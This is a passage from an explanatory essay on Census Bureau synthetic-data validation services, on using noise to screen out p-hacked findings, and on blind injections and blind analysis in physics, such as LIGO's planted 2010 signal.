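*Usage and outcomes of the Synthetic Data Server*, a preliminary report by Vilhuber and Abowd (2015), describes a study by Marianne Bertrand and two fellow economists of how much of a couple's income the wife earns. In several datasets, the number of couples dropped sharply at the point where the wife began to earn more than her husband. The synthetic SIPP data showed no such drop, but the evidence from the other datasets gave the team reason to doubt that result. They asked for validation, and the drop was there in the confidential data.

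Results for the business database were mixed. Vilhuber and Abowd measured how far the confidence intervals from the two versions overlapped, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average overlap was 0.87 for one validation request, but 0.22, 0.16 and 0.10 for the other three. Four requests are too few to estimate how often findings hold up.

Newer methods may change fewer conclusions. In 2026, Bureau researchers Freiman, Totty and Dajani presented a prototype of a fully synthetic American Community Survey, intended for developing analyses before validation. *Fully Synthetic Data for the American Community Survey* reports that the prototype preserved 90% of statistical conclusions. The survey's existing public-use file preserved 94%, so the data researchers already use change some conclusions too. These figures are not directly comparable with Stanley and Totty's 63%, since the data and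 analyses differ.

### Whether the service still runs, and who would trust it

The SIPP service appears to have survived the ban. The Bureau introduced a new access and validation process in July 2024, and its instructions were still online in July 2025. Brookings' *What's the noise?*, written after the 2026 order, lists the SIPP Synthetic Beta and its validation process as exempt. More generally, Hart's *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026) says the Bureau still allows synthetic data for developing code to run on a validation server, but not as the final protection for a published product. An agency can therefore still let researchers study altered data and test their findings on the originals.

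An archived Census Bureau page from 2013, *Synthetic Longitudinal Business Database (SynLBD)*, offers validation, but it is unclear whether the Bureau still accepts requests.

Running such a service takes a lot of work. Stanley and Totty recall that staff checked and ran each program by hand, and that programs often failed because of missing files or incompatible software. Staff then had to review the output for confidentiality. Much of this could be automated, but the SIPP service as designed would be hard to expand to many more users.

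Limits on output also inconvenience honest users. By August 2015, researchers on only five of the business database's 79 projects had asked for validation. Vilhuber and Abowd found that 60% of the requests sought more output than the confidentiality rules allowed. Screening still needs some limit, because a hacker with unlimited tests would eventually pass.

A validation service also partly addresses the objection to secret tests. Outsiders cannot inspect the confidential records, but a sceptical journal or rival can ask the Bureau to run the same code again. That would expose a researcher who misreported the result, but not an error or deception by the Bureau, which both holds the data and runs the test.

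Someone must also decide how much noise to add. Hart argues that the Bureau presented the strength of its privacy protection as a technical setting, when it was a policy decision about acceptable risk. Choosing a noise level to stop hackers would also be a policy decision. The best level depends on how much harm a false finding does compared with the loss of a sound one, and statisticians have no special authority to decide that.

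### Planted signals and blind analysis in physics

Physicists also alter data on purpose, but mostly to keep experts' expectations from biasing their analysis. The best-known case comes from LIGO, a pair of US detectors built to find gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that colliding stars and black holes produce. In September 2010, a few authorised people secretly moved the detectors' mirrors to imitate such a wave. The other scientists knew that a signal might be planted, but not whether this one was.

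The collaboration spent about six months on the analysis. It estimated that chance disturbances would produce a signal this strong only about once in 7,000 years, and it wrote a paper announcing the discovery. In March 2011, it opened a sealed envelope and learned that the signal had been planted.

LIGO tested its scientists with a blind injection, a fake signal added to the data without their knowledge. The test showed that they could detect a real signal and carry the analysis through to publication. They were right to find the planted wave, because it really was in the data, so the test exposed no mistake. They were also comparing the data with waves that physics had already predicted, whereas a bait misleads people who have no theory to guide them. Hundreds of people spent time working on an event that had never happened.

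In *Blind analysis*, MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) recommend that researchers in other sciences also finalise their methods using altered data before they see the true results. For example, a computer might add a secret constant to every measurement. The analysts can still find errors in their code and decide which measurements to exclude, but they cannot tell whether a choice moves the answer towards the one they want.

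Adding a secret constant to every value of the outcome would not stop the hacker. The outcome's correlation with each column would stay the same, so the column that fitted best before would still fit best.

Shuffling the outcomes among the records, another form of blinding, would stop him, because a column that matched the shuffled outcomes would usually fail on the real ones. But the informed proposer would also learn nothing from the shuffled data, and would have to guess which of his two candidates was right. Baits need noise weak enough to leave him some evidence, whereas blind analysis can hide the answer completely because the analyst will see the real data later. Only the analyst's own commitment then prevents a new search.

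### Has anyone measured the effect on hackers?

These systems do not measure how many p-hackers the noise screens out. Stanley and Totty suggest that validation could make p-hacking difficult, because researchers do not know what the confidential data will show and can submit only a limited number of requests. They did not test this. Their 94 comparisons measure how accurate the synthetic data are, and nobody in the exercise was searching for a false finding. Echenique and He write that the practical usefulness of their proposal still needs to be evaluated in "more specific and realistic domains".

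The records of a validation service could not easily settle the question. A researcher who searched the data for a finding may never ask for validation if the finding would fail. The 74 business database projects without a request could also have been abandoned, unfinished or run by students learning to use the data. Even when a finding fails, the Bureau cannot tell whether the researcher searched for it or started with a reasonable theory that turned out to be wrong.

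An experiment could separate these cases by controlling what participants know. The experimenter would plant a true cause in a wide dataset and give only some participants a short list of candidates that included it. Each participant would receive either the raw data or a noisy release, at random, and submit one proposal for testing on the raw data. If the theory is right, noise should sharply reduce the pass rate of participants without a list and barely change the pass rate of those with one. The proposals from participants without a list would also show whether real hackers choose the perfect match, as the model predicts, or distrust a column that fits too well.
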